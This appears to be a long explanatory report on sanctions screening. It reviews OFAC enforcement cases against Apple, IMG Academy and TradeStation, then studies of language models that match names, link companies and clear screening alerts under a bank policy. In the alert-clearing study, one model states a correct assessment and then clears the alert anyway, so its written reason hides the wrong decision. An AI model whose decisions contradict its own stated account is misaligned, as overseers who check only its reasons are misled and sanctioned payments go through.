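Better name matching would have prevented Apple's apparent sanctions violations. OFAC's *Apple, Inc. Settles Potential Civil Liability for Apparent Violations* describes a $466,912 settlement in November 2019 over dealings with SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company that sold apps through Apple's store. OFAC had put SIS and its majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic, on the SDN List in February 2015 under the drug-trafficking programme.

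Apple screened its app developers against the new sanctions list on the day one of them, SIS, was listed. Apple's records had the company as "SIS DOO", but the list had "SIS d.o.o.", and the software found no match. Apple attributed the failure to the capital letters, according to Arnold & Porter (2019). An exact comparison that ignored capitals would still have failed, because the full stops differ too.

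Programmers normally deal with this by converting both names to lower case, removing punctuation and dropping the company suffix ("d.o.o." is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd"). Both names then become "sis". That catches the listed company, but a three-letter name will also match many innocent companies, so someone has to compare addresses and owners afterwards.

Apple also had the full name of the company's owner, Stjepanovic, but it was in an "account administrator" field that Apple did not screen, LexBlog reports. An agent with access to the whole customer record might have found his name there, even if it had missed the company.

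Apple improved its software in February 2017, but the violations continued until May. By then it had collected more than $1 million from customers who downloaded the sanctioned company's apps, according to Orrick's *OFAC announces settlement with company that allegedly processed payments for sanctioned entity* (2019). OFAC called Apple's conduct reckless, but Apple had reported the violations itself, and it paid less than half of what it had collected.

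### IMG Academy and the names on the contract

IMG Academy had no sanctions screening. Between 2018 and 2022 it signed yearly enrolment agreements with two parents whose full names matched their entries on the SDN List. OFAC (2026) counted 89 apparent violations: six agreements and 83 transactions to pay the bills. OFAC said minimal checks at any stage would have revealed the problem.

The parents seldom paid in their own names. Other people and companies, mostly in Mexico, wired money to the school's US bank account, and the school charged credit cards that the parents had put on file. None of the senders of the wires was listed, so a bank that screened the sender and the school would have found nothing, however good its software. The parents' names were on the school's contracts and invoices. A firm that uses an agent to screen payments should give it the contract behind each payment, because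 the party who owes the money may not be the one who sends it.

The academy told OFAC about the violations as soon as it learned of them, but OFAC had already opened an investigation, so the report did not count as voluntary self-disclosure. OFAC accepted that the academy might not have known that the parents were listed. It still found "reckless disregard", because the academy knew whom it was invoicing and never checked whether they were listed.

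### TradeStation and the alerts that stopped

TradeStation Securities, an online brokerage in Florida, settled with OFAC for $1,110,661 on March 17, 2026. It checked its customers against the SDN List every day, but its violations concerned their location. US sanctions forbid services to people in some places even if they are not listed. From June 2021 to June 2022, customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea made 481 trades worth $4,442,645 on its mobile app.

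TradeStation had two defences, both based on a user's IP address, the number that shows roughly where a device connects to the internet. A firewall blocked addresses from sanctioned places, and a separate tool checked the address at login. After the firm introduced new software for its mobile app in 2018, the login tool detected the address of TradeStation's own server in the United States instead of the user's, so it let every mobile user in. The firewall still worked until June 21, 2021, when an employee switched it off to install an update and forgot to switch it on again.

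TradeStation also lost two ways of checking whether it was blocking logins from sanctioned places. It had an automated test that imitated such logins, but its internet and cloud providers blocked the test traffic before it reached the firm's systems. The firm dropped the test in November 2021 and did not replace it. A paid service had also been sending daily emails about blocked login attempts. An employee let the subscription lapse in September 2021, and for more than eight months nobody asked why the emails had stopped.

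An empty alert queue can mean that nobody from Iran has tried to log in or that the alert system is broken, and an agent that only waits for alerts can't tell which. The firm could send a fake forbidden login through the whole system every day and have the agent raise an alarm if no alert arrives.

OFAC (2026) counted it against TradeStation that the firm had received a cautionary letter about its location checks earlier in 2021. But TradeStation disclosed the violations itself, fixed them quickly and had earned less than $2,000 from them. OFAC cut the base penalty of $2,221,322 in half. TradeStation had slightly more violations than Bank of America but paid 25 cents per dollar of forbidden business, compared with Bank of America's 79 cents.

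### One large case dominates most years

OFAC's 14 public cases in 2025 brought more than $265 million in penalties and settlements, according to Sidley. About 81 percent of that came from GVA Capital, the San Francisco venture firm that managed Kerimov's money. The 2024 total was about $49 million, from 12 actions. Without GVA, the 2025 total would have been about $50 million, so that one firm accounts for nearly all of the fivefold rise. Similarly, a settlement with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance made up most of the $1.5 billion total in 2023, according to Paul, Weiss.

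The 2026 total had reached at least $293 million by early December. Adani Enterprises, an Indian conglomerate, accounts for $275 million. OFAC (2026) says the company bought gas from a Dubai trader despite red flags that it came from Iran, and caused US banks to process the payments. The rest comes from settlements with Bank of America, IMG Academy and TradeStation, and $3,777,000 from an individual who OFAC (2026) says helped manage Syrian property companies. The total excludes an August settlement with Rice Lake Weighing Systems, which OFAC's *Recent Actions* lists without an amount.

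Screening failures cost Apple, IMG Academy, TradeStation and Bank of America between about $470,000 and $12 million each. GVA's and Adani's penalties were more than ten times as large as any of these, and both depended on the firms' failure to act on warnings they had received. A firm deciding how much to spend on screening would therefore learn little from the average of these figures.

### Cases that never reach the record

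OFAC can publish a case only if somebody discovers the violation. Bank of America found the full extent of its routing problem after a subpoena. IMG Academy thoroughly reviewed its conduct after new owners took over and hired a new chief legal officer. Without these events, some of the violations might still be unknown.

Lookbacks are also better at finding missed names than hidden ownership. A bank usually runs one by comparing old payments with the SDN List, which finds parties whose names were already on the list. The same search would not find a sanctioned owner's hidden 60 percent stake in Harbour Light. Published cases therefore probably overstate the share of violations that come from bad name screening rather than hidden ownership.

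The record can make a careful firm look worse than a careless one. Suppose one bank lets 50 forbidden payments through, then finds and reports 40 of them. Another lets 500 through and finds 20. If OFAC publishes both cases, the first bank appears to have twice as many violations.

Some violations known to OFAC also stay private. TradeStation's 2021 cautionary letter became public only because OFAC mentioned it in the 2026 release, and many other firms may have received similar letters.

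Enforcement releases also leave out correct decisions. OFAC reported 475 violations by Bank of America but not how many payments to blocked parties the bank stopped over the same years, so readers cannot calculate its failure rate. OFAC also does not publish cases in which a bank wrongly refuses a lawful payment. An AI agent that learned from these releases would see hundreds of payments that a firm should have stopped and none that it should have let through, and would probably become too cautious.

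OFAC blames none of these four failures on an AI agent. Most of the conduct took place several years ago, and because OFAC has ten years to bring a case, settlements over agents that banks install now could still appear in 2036. Until then, a bank that wants to know how often an agent makes mistakes has to test it on cases with known answers.

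## Tests of AI at matching names and linking companies

Researchers have tested AI models on thousands of pairs of records with known answers. In most of these tests, the model has to decide whether two records describe the same person or company, as the reviewer did with Aleksandr Ivanov. Only a few tests require it to identify who owns a company, which is the harder question for a payee like Harbour Light Trading.

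### How software scores two names

The similarity scoring that triggered the Ivanov alert is called fuzzy matching. Its simplest measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other. "Aleksandr" becomes "Aleksander" with one insertion, so the distance is 1.

Edit distance can rate a different company's name as a closer match than a variant of the right one. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, give the example of the company NPC International. "NVC International", a different company, is one substitution away. "N.P.C. Int'l", the same company, is 12 edits away (three added full stops, eight deleted letters and one letter changed to an apostrophe). If the score is 1 minus the distance divided by the length of the longer name, the wrong company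 gets 94 percent and the right one 29 percent, so software that raised alerts at 80 percent would flag only the wrong one.

If the kind of name cleaning that would have caught Apple's "SIS DOO" also expands common abbreviations, the missed name "N.P.C. Int'l" becomes an exact match. Cleaning doesn't remove the false match with "NVC International", which still scores 94 percent.

### Precision, recall and F1

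Most of these studies report precision, recall and a combination of the two called F1. Precision is the share of a system's claimed matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that the system finds. If 10 of 1,000 alerts are true matches, and a system picks out 12 alerts of which 9 are correct, its precision is 75 percent and its recall is 90 percent.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

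F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 = 2 × correct matches / (2 × correct matches + false matches + missed matches)

Both forms give 82 percent here. The second form shows that F1 weights false matches and missed matches equally, although only a missed match can be a sanctions violation.

### The Federal Reserve test

Allen and Hatfield of the Federal Reserve Board took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. They paired each with an identical copy, a variant of the same name or address, a deceptively similar but different one, and an unrelated one, making 2,756 pairs. They asked a larger and a smaller language model from each of the Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova families to score each pair from 0 to 100.

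The best fuzzy method cleaned the text and chose among several similarity measures. Averaged over alert thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models produced 92 percent fewer false matches than this method and detected 11 percent more true ones. The smaller models produced 80 percent fewer false matches than the fuzzy method and detected about as many true ones as the larger models.

Ordinary software could achieve much of the models' gain in detection if the text is cleaned first. On raw text, the models found 40 percent more true matches than the average fuzzy method. After Allen and Hatfield cleaned the text, the models found only about 17 percent more. Cleaning did little to reduce the difference in false matches.

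The models mostly gave scores near 0 or near 100, so the choice of threshold hardly affected their results. That makes a system easier to set up, but it also means a bank can't rely on a lower threshold to catch matches the model missed. If a true match scores 5, lowering the threshold from 95 to 80 won't catch it.

The test left out the names of individuals, like Ivanov, because many of those on OFAC's lists are phonetic spellings from other languages. It covered ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Allen and Hatfield chose countries whose data they could check themselves, but they note that Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common origin languages on OFAC's lists. Another language model, GPT-4o, helped write the close variants, so they may be closer to what a model tends to produce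 than to what an evader would type.

Half the pairs were also true matches, a far higher share than a bank would see. In a test like this one, a matcher that finds 99 percent of true matches and wrongly accepts 1 percent of the others would have a precision of 99 percent. If only one alert in 1,000 were a true match, the same matcher would flag about ten innocent people for each true match, and its precision would be about 9 percent. It would still save a lot of work, but someone would have to check the flagged alerts before freezing any money.

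### Sending only the uncertain pairs to a model

Language models are slower than fuzzy matching. The larger models took an average of 180 seconds to compare 400 pairs, while the fuzzy methods took about 0.007 seconds. At that rate, such a model would take 75 minutes to compare one payee with 10,000 list entries one after another.

Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade, which uses the cheap method first and the expensive one only when needed:

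1. If the two strings are identical, count them as a match.
2. Otherwise, calculate the fuzzy score.
3. Below 45, count them as different. Above 98, count them as a match.
4. Send everything in between to a language model.

The cascade cut the larger models' average time for 400 pairs to 99 seconds, and to 49 seconds for the fastest of these models, with almost no change in accuracy. However, Allen and Hatfield chose the limits of 45 and 98 using results from their own test data, and other names may need different limits.

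The lower limit carries more legal risk, because the cascade clears every pair that scores below it without sending it to a model. A name in Cyrillic shares almost no characters with the same name in Latin letters, so the pair would score far below 45 unless the bank first converted one name to the other's alphabet. The cascade would clear the pair even though a model might have matched the names. A bank using a cascade should regularly send a sample of low-scoring pairs to a model or a person.

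### Personal names and the opposite mistake

Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026), in *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, tested the matching of individuals' names using 50,000 pairs from identity checks at Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform, whose risk staff labelled the pairs. Fuzzy matching based on edit distance had an F1 of 72.6 percent, and GPT-4o had 91.1 percent. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, had the highest F1, 99.4 percent, after they trained it first to split Indian names into their parts and then to match them.

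Dream11 wants to confirm that two documents belong to the same user. If its model wrongly accepts a pair, an impostor may get through, and if it wrongly rejects one, a legitimate user has to contact customer service. The consequences are reversed in sanctions screening, where accepting a match stops the payment and rejecting it lets the payment through. The trained model had 99.95 percent precision and 98.9 percent recall, which suits Dream11, but a bank using it to clear alerts would wrongly clear about 11 in every 1,000 true matches.

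### OpenSanctions Pairs

The largest public test, *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026), contains 755,540 labelled pairs of records from OpenSanctions, a database that combines sanctions lists, registers of politicians, company registers and other public sources. The pairs come from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. OpenSanctions' analysts had labelled most of them while deciding which records to merge.

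Some pairs are hard to judge even when the records give more than a name. Two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons have the same name and country. OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1, although their national identity numbers and fathers' names differ.

That matcher combines 18 measures, including similarity of names, dates and identifiers. Its F1 score was 91.3 percent, compared with 99.0 percent for GPT-4o, the best-performing language model. The table shows results for models that were given no worked examples or optimised prompt.

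| Matcher | F1 (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Missed per 1,000 true matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 91.33 | 84.46 | 99.42 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 98.95 | 98.78 | 99.11 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.53 | 98.37 | 98.69 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 97.76 | 96.24 | 99.33 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.45 | 99.11 | 92.05 | 80 |

A bank that chose by F1 score would choose Claude Opus 4.5 over the rule-based matcher, but it would then miss about 14 times as many true matches. Under strict liability, each missed match could be a violation, even if the bank stopped few innocent customers.

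Recall alone can also be misleading. A program that always answered "match" would have 100 percent recall and, because 77 percent of the pairs are true matches, an F1 of 87 percent, but it would stop every payment. The rule-based matcher wrongly labeled about 62 percent of the non-matching pairs as matches, compared with about 4 percent for GPT-4o. If one alert in 1,000 were a true match and these rates held, a bank using the rule-based matcher instead of GPT-4o would review well over 100,000 extra alerts for each additional match it caught.

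A bank could instead set a limit on missed matches and choose the system with the fewest false matches among those within the limit. It would need to compare the systems on its own alerts, because the balance between missed and false matches depends heavily on how many of those alerts are true.

### Pairs that are always matches

Of the OpenSanctions pairs, 33.6 percent are records of offices held by politicians, and all of them are labeled as matches. When an analyst merges two records of a politician, the database also merges the attached office records, without anyone judging them separately.

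Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these pairs inflate F1, but argue that they inflate it equally for every method, so the rankings don't change. That is true only if every method matches these pairs equally well. The pairs make up about 44 percent of all true matches, so they could affect recall considerably. If all of Claude Opus 4.5's missed matches were among the pairs that analysts had judged, it missed about 14 percent of the true matches in that group, compared with 8 percent overall. If many of the missed matches were records of offices, it did better on people and companies than the table suggests. A bank would need separate results for people and companies.

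The instructions may also have affected the results. Smith and colleagues told the models to look for contradictions, and some models treated a one-digit difference in a date or identity number as proof that two records didn't match. Most of the records are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

OpenSanctions now uses language models on its own database. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* describes giving each pair of records to one model that proposes a decision and another that looks for reasons to reject it. If they disagree, a person decides. Models correctly separated the records of deputy councillors from two Austrian villages, Schlins and Schruns, despite a similarity score of 0.97. But OpenSanctions has also seen models treat it as doubtful that a defence minister could later become prime minister. A second model helps only when the two make different mistakes,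 so a bank copying this arrangement should also have people check some of the cases where the models agree.

### Names in different scripts

The language models' errors in OpenSanctions Pairs came mainly from small data-entry errors and names written in different scripts. Only 3.83 percent of the pairs match a Latin name with a non-Latin one, so a model can do badly on them and still have an excellent overall score. A bank with many Russian or Arab customers should test those names separately.

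A model's judgement of whether two names belong to the same person can change with the script they are written in. Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, collected 601 pairs of names, each pair belonging to one person, including pseudonyms and birth names. They asked small open models about each pair in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. When asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1 percent of the pairs in Latin letters and 8.5 percent in Devanagari. It was right about more than 98 percent of the pairs that belonged to different people, because it answered no to almost every pair.

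Much of the problem was the model's threshold for answering yes. When Gopal and colleagues added a fixed amount to its "yes" score, its average accuracy across matching and non-matching Devanagari pairs rose from 52.5 to 87.9 percent. A firm could make the same adjustment for each script if it had enough labelled pairs. Other models need a different correction. Gemma-2-2b erred in the opposite direction, accepting most pairs, including many in which the names belonged to different people.

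### Larger files and more false matches

An agent researching a company must decide whether each new record it finds belongs in the company's file. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, tested how this decision changes with the number of verified records already in the file, while keeping the new record the same. They used French government suppliers, whose registration numbers gave the correct answers, and showed the models only names, cities and postcodes.

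The tests included two 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted 0.5 percent of records from similarly named companies when the file held one record, and 24.5 percent when it held 16. Haiku 5.5's rate rose from zero to 22 percent. Both models also accepted many more of the correct records, with Sonnet 5 rising from 11 to 71 percent. As the file grew, six open models became only slightly better at telling correct records from wrong ones, and mostly became more likely to accept records of either kind.

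One mistake also made the next more likely. When a file of four records included one from the wrong company, Haiku 5.5 accepted a second record from that company 14.2 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent when all four were correct. This could be serious in an ownership check. An agent that confused Harbour Light with a namesake elsewhere might add the other company's shareholders to the total and push a lawful company over 50 percent.

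The false-match rate did not rise in a second test on Czech and Bulgarian companies, where a single record with a full address was usually enough to identify the company. So the risk is greatest when each record is weak evidence. Han and colleagues recommend using labelled examples to set the cut-off for accepting a record. An agent could also check each new filing against a registration number before using it.

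### Parents and subsidiaries with unrelated names

A company's name may have nothing in common with its owner's. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, tested whether software could link the two. The CorpFam test has 54,864 pairs from US government contract records, in which suppliers report their ultimate parent. Gupta sorted the pairs by how much the names reveal about the relationship.

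| Names of the two companies | Share of true links | Best recall |
|---|---|---|
| Identical after cleaning | 55.0% | 100% |
| Share a distinctive word | 21.5% | 64.3% |
| Share no distinctive word | 23.5% | 4.7% |

HEICO Corp owns Blue Aerospace LLC, for example, but a reader could not tell that from their names. Gupta reports recall for each group because F1 depends on the share of pairs in the group that are true links. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 98.6 percent for pairs with identical names and 18.5 percent for pairs whose names share a word.

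Gupta's full list had 114,230 companies, which make about 6.5 billion possible pairs, so software first has to select a manageable number to compare. Gupta tried seven selection methods, including by sound, by address and by meaning. Together they selected 13 million pairs but left out 93.2 percent of the true links between companies with unrelated names, so a language model that judges only the selected pairs could not find those links.

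Addresses helped little because only 5.9 percent of the parents appeared in the data as suppliers, and the rest had no address there. An early version of one model seemed to do very well on unrelated names, but Gupta found that it had learned to recognise missing addresses rather than ownership.

The links were mostly real. Gupta checked 794 links between companies with unrelated names against the subsidiary lists that US public companies file with the securities regulator, and confirmed 64.2 percent. Checking against a randomly chosen parent's list confirmed only 0.16 percent. An agent that could find and read such filings might do much better than the matchers, but Gupta did not test one. CorpFam records only each company's ultimate parent, not ownership percentages or the companies in between.

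### An agent that searches the news

Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, tested an agent that searches the web for a person's name and reads the top ten results. It uses a language model to judge whether each page describes that person, how negative the page is, and how risky the reported activity is. It then gives the person a score from 0 to 1, with an explanation.

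The test used Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-Mini. Prolific computer scientists, chosen because they were unlikely to have bad press, had average scores of 0.015 to 0.029. Politicians and other public officials averaged 0.063 to 0.087, people on regulators' watchlists 0.167 to 0.179, and people on the SDN List 0.730 to 0.863.

The large gap between scientists and listed people is limited evidence of the agent's ability. Web pages about someone on the SDN List often mention the sanctions, so the agent may just have found the listing, which a bank can check directly. Well-known scientists also have plenty of harmless coverage, unlike an ordinary customer who shares a name with a criminal. Chernakov and colleagues report averages and score distributions but not how many people the agent would wrongly flag or miss at a given cut-off.

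The agent searched only English-language sources and assessed people, not companies. A shell company like Harbour Light might have no news coverage. A low score would then show only that the agent had found nothing bad, and a bank should not treat it as evidence about the owners.

### Ownership chains remain mostly untested

Researchers working with Italy's central bank ran the closest test to an ownership decision. In *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy*, Nishat, Coletta and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on an anonymised map of company shareholdings and then asked them 13,008 questions about it, including some about a company's ultimate controller. They defined one company as controlling another if it owns more than half of it, counting stakes held by companies it already controls.

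That calculation resembles the 50 Percent Rule, but it requires more than half and considers one controller at a time. The share of exactly correct answers ranged from 38 to 90 percent, depending on the model and training method. Nishat and colleagues combined seven kinds of question in that figure, including simple ones about who owns shares, so the score for ultimate control alone could be quite different. They also tested whether models could answer from what they had learned in training, whereas a bank's agent would read current documents.

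None of these researchers gave a model a sanctions list and incomplete ownership records and asked whether a company was blocked. The newest models in these studies, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5, were tested only on matching company records. The tests also did not require a model to follow a bank's written policy, whereas *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) does.

A firm could build an ownership test by inventing companies with known shareholders, writing their filings in several languages, and removing some of the documents. The possible answers should be "blocked", "not blocked" and "undecided", and the firm should count separately how often the agent clears a blocked company and how often it claims certainty without the necessary documents. The firm should also check the ownership stakes the agent extracted, because the agent can reach the right decision from wrong percentages.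 OFAC's five worked examples could serve as the first cases, though the answers may well be in a model's training data.

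## A test of AI at clearing alerts under a written policy

Besides matching two records, a bank reviewer has to follow a written policy on how much evidence it takes to clear an alert, and escalate any alert that falls short. Mehmet Murat Huyut, who works for the Turkish bank Kuveyt Türk, tested AI models on that job in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, dated November 2026.

Huyut pre-registered the test, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before running any model on the study data, so that nobody could pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. The three models were open-weight, so a bank can download and run them itself. That matters in Turkey, where banks must keep their main information systems in the country.

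### The invented customers

The watch list came from the British and EU sanctions lists. It had 7,103 entries for individuals, each with at least one date of birth. Huyut had planned to include OFAC's SDN List too, but could not reach its download server on the day.

The test used 12,200 invented customers, 1,200 of whom represented people on the list. Their names were written in six ways, with 200 customers for each: the exact name, a known alias, a Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name, a Turkish rendering of a Cyrillic name, a changed word order or dropped part, and one or two typing errors. Half of the 1,200 had a date of birth that matched the list, and the other half had a small error that the policy tolerates, such as a swapped day and month, a year off by one, or one wrong digit in the day.

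The other 11,000 customers were innocent. Some were namesakes, who had a listed person's name but a date of birth at least five years from any date on that person's entry. "Near-name" customers shared a listed person's date of birth but had a different, similar-looking family name. The rest were a general population with random dates of birth.

### The policy and the three rules

In the first stage, fuzzy matching compared every customer with the watch list and raised an alert for a score of 85 or more out of 100. This produced 5,823 alerts. In the second stage, the models decided whether to clear or escalate each one under a 291-word bank policy, which gives two grounds for clearing:

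- The customer's date of birth conflicts with every date on the list entry. Small slips do not count as conflicts.
- The customer's name is different from every name and alias on the entry. Variations in spelling, transliteration or word order do not make it a different name, and neither does a missing part.

A different nationality is not enough by itself. Unless there is clear evidence on one of the two grounds, the reviewer must escalate.

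The models were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Gemma-4-31B. For each alert, a model received the policy, the customer's details and the full list entry. It assessed the name (same, variant or different) and the date (match, minor discrepancy or conflict), and gave a decision and a reason. Huyut counted unreadable answers as escalations, which is the safe choice for a bank but can make a model with badly formatted answers look careful.

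Three simple rules handled the same alerts for comparison. The first escalated every alert, and the second, a strict date rule, escalated only exact date matches. The third, the "policy rule", cleared alerts with conflicting dates and escalated any others with a fuzzy score of at least 85. Every alert from the first stage scored at least 85, so in practice the policy rule decided only on dates.

### Listed people who never raised an alert

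The largest losses came before any model received an alert. Huyut ran the first stage twice, once with fuzzy matching alone and once with an embedding search added. An embedding model turns each name, in any script, into a list of numbers, and software then measures how close two lists are.

| How the name was written | Found by fuzzy matching | With embeddings added |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 100% | 100% |
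| Alias | 100% | 100% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |
| Turkish rendering of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Changed order or dropped part | 100% | 100% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |

A Turkish bank might write "Abd al-Rahman" as "Abdurrahman", which turns three words into one. Embeddings helped more with Cyrillic names, where the list entry often includes the original script.

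Fuzzy matching alone lost 83 of the 1,200 listed people, 62 of them with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. No model lost more than 25 in the second stage. A bank with many Turkish customers should therefore improve its name search before it worries about which model reviews the alerts. When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed real screening systems, it also found that some firms could not easily detect variant names or names with non-Latin characters, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026).

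### Missed people and innocent customers

The next table covers the 1,117 listed people for whom fuzzy matching raised the right alert, and shows the results as Huyut had registered them. The last column gives the number of innocent customers sent to a second reviewer per 1,000 screened.

| Method | Listed people missed | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 0% | 135.5 |
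| Strict date rule | 49.1% | 24.4 |
| Policy rule | 1.8% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.5% | 0.6 |

On these figures, Gemma looks better than the policy rule in both respects. It escalated seven innocent customers, while the rule escalated 298. The rule could not clear near-name customers because their dates matched and it could not determine whether two similar surnames were the same.

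But most of the reduction in innocent customers escalated did not require AI. Just by comparing dates of birth, the policy rule already escalated 82 percent fewer of them than escalating everything would have. The models could clear only some of the rest, and a real bank may have fewer such cases, because few innocent people have both a similar name and the same date of birth as someone on a sanctions list. Models might help more when a list entry or payment message has no date of birth, as in the harder version of the Ivanov payment, but Huyut left out list entries without one.

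### How a date error passed the safety test

A model passed the registered safety test if the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval put its miss rate for listed people less than 2 percentage points above the policy rule's. All three models passed. Huyut then noticed that the policy rule had missed some listed people. This should have been impossible, because the rule clears an alert only when the dates conflict, and none of the listed people were supposed to have conflicting dates.

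The fault was in the program that generated the customers:

1. To create a small slip, the program sometimes changed one digit of the day of birth. A listed date of 30 March might become 31 March.
2. If the new day was 0 or above 28, the program replaced it with 18, probably to avoid impossible dates.
3. The customer's date of birth was then 18 March. Both digits had changed, so under the policy this was a real conflict.
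4. This happened to 21 customers, 20 of whom had raised the right alert. The policy rule correctly cleared all 20, and the scoring counted each as a missed listed person.
5. DeepSeek and Gemma escalated all 20, and Qwen escalated 19. The policy told them to clear these alerts, but the scoring gave them credit.

Without these customers, the policy rule missed none of the 1,097 listed people, while DeepSeek missed 21, Qwen 24 and Gemma 17. The upper ends of the confidence intervals rose to between 2.5 and 3.2 percentage points, above the 2-point margin, so no model passed. The corrected result leaves open whether the models were more than 2 points worse than the rule. But a 2-point margin is generous under strict liability, since a model could pass while missing almost 20 more listed people in every 1,000 than the rule.

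Huyut reports both results and says there was a warning in the pilot, when the policy rule missed two people and nobody investigated. A rule that should make no mistakes is an easy way to check test data, because any mistake points to a fault in the data. Huyut had used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, to write the experiment's code and later to trace the error, so the tool was probably involved in both making the mistake and finding it.

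Removing the 21 customers is right for testing whether a model can apply the policy as well as a few lines of code. But it also removes cases a bank would care about, because those customers stood for listed people whose birthdays were wrong by more than the policy tolerates, and real records may contain such mistakes. A human reviewer who saw the same name, month and year might well have escalated them despite the policy. The rule's perfect score depends on no listed person having a birth date that conflicts with their list entry, and a forged passport could easily defeat the rule.

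The rule also loses its advantage when the first stage includes embeddings. The extra search found 22 more listed people but also raised alerts on about 500 more innocent customers. The policy rule cleared many of the new alerts, including some for real listed people, because their fuzzy scores were below 85, while the models could judge the names. With the 21 faulty customers removed, the rule escalated 1,099 listed people and the models between about 1,092 and 1,100. Gemma matched the rule while escalating 0.6 innocent customers per 1,000, compared with the rule's 24.3. A bank could catch more listed people by escalating every alert without a date conflict, whatever its fuzzy score, but Huyut did not test how many innocent customers that would affect.

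### How each model went wrong

The models missed similar numbers of people for different reasons. This table excludes the faulty customers.

| Model | Missed | Called the dates a conflict | Called the names different | Cleared despite its own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

DeepSeek mostly treated slips allowed under the policy as conflicts. Some models in the OpenSanctions Pairs test made the same mistake with one-digit differences. Gemma's misses came mainly from treating changes in word order and typing errors as evidence of a different name. This probably also explains why it escalated so few innocent customers.

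Qwen usually assessed both the name and the date correctly and then cleared the alert anyway. Suppose the list has an Aleksander Ivanov, born 12 March 1958, and the customer is "IVANOV ALEKSANDR", born 3 December 1958. An answer with Qwen's fault might look like this invented one:

| Part of the answer | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Variant |
| Date of birth | Minor discrepancy |
| Reason | The name parts are reversed and one letter is missing. Day and month appear to be swapped, which the policy does not treat as a conflict. |
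| Decision | Clear |

The reason describes both differences accurately and applies the policy properly. The mistake appears only in the decision, so a supervisor who read only the reason would miss it. This could easily happen in practice, because banks keep written reasons partly so that somebody can check them. In its *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019), the Wolfsberg Group, an association of 13 large banks, expects reviewers to record their rationale for each decision.

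Software can catch this fault without interpreting the explanation. It should escalate any alert where the model rates the name as the same or a variant and the date as a match or minor discrepancy, regardless of the model's decision. In Huyut's data, that check would have cut Qwen's misses from 24, the most of any model, to seven, the fewest.

These faults barely showed in the overall accuracy figures. The models assessed dates correctly in more than 98 percent of alerts, and their decisions matched their own assessments at least 98.6 percent of the time. A bank that saw only those percentages could reasonably conclude that the models were ready to clear alerts by themselves.

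### Dividing the work between code, models and people

Huyut proposes that code should compare the dates and the model should judge only the names. The model could clear an alert on the name alone only when it was confident and the customer's name was not a near-transliteration of the listed one. People would then check a sample of the cleared alerts. Huyut did not test this arrangement.

Code should compare dates under a fixed policy, since having the models do it brought no benefit. If the models' name judgments stayed the same, date-comparison code and the consistency check would together have reduced the misses to roughly 3 for DeepSeek, 1 for Qwen and 11 for Gemma. These estimates are optimistic, because a model that had called the dates a conflict might also have judged the name wrongly, and a model asked only about names might answer differently.

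The condition on near-transliterations is harder to apply, because the bank needs a way to decide which names qualify. If it uses a fuzzy score, it will escalate most near-name customers and lose most of the saving from using a model. If it relies on the model, Gemma would repeat its mistake, because it would have to recognise the same variants it had been calling different names. The models also reported no confidence levels in this test, so a bank would have to check whether any they did report were reliable.

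I expect the division of work to help most with Qwen or DeepSeek, which seldom classified a variant of a name as a different name. But DeepSeek would probably save less time, because it escalated 206 innocent customers, compared with Gemma's seven.

### Checking the alerts a model clears

Huyut recommends drawing the human sample from cleared alerts, partly because of a coming EU rule on human intervention in automated decisions. Cleared alerts are where the legal risk lies. A second reviewer can correct a wrong escalation, but nobody looks again at an alert the model has wrongly cleared. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), based on work with more than 150 firms, reports that poor alert handling has led firms to clear true matches.

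But a random sample will rarely contain a listed person. The FCA found that 95 percent of firms using automated or repeat screening had identified no true match among their customers since 2022.

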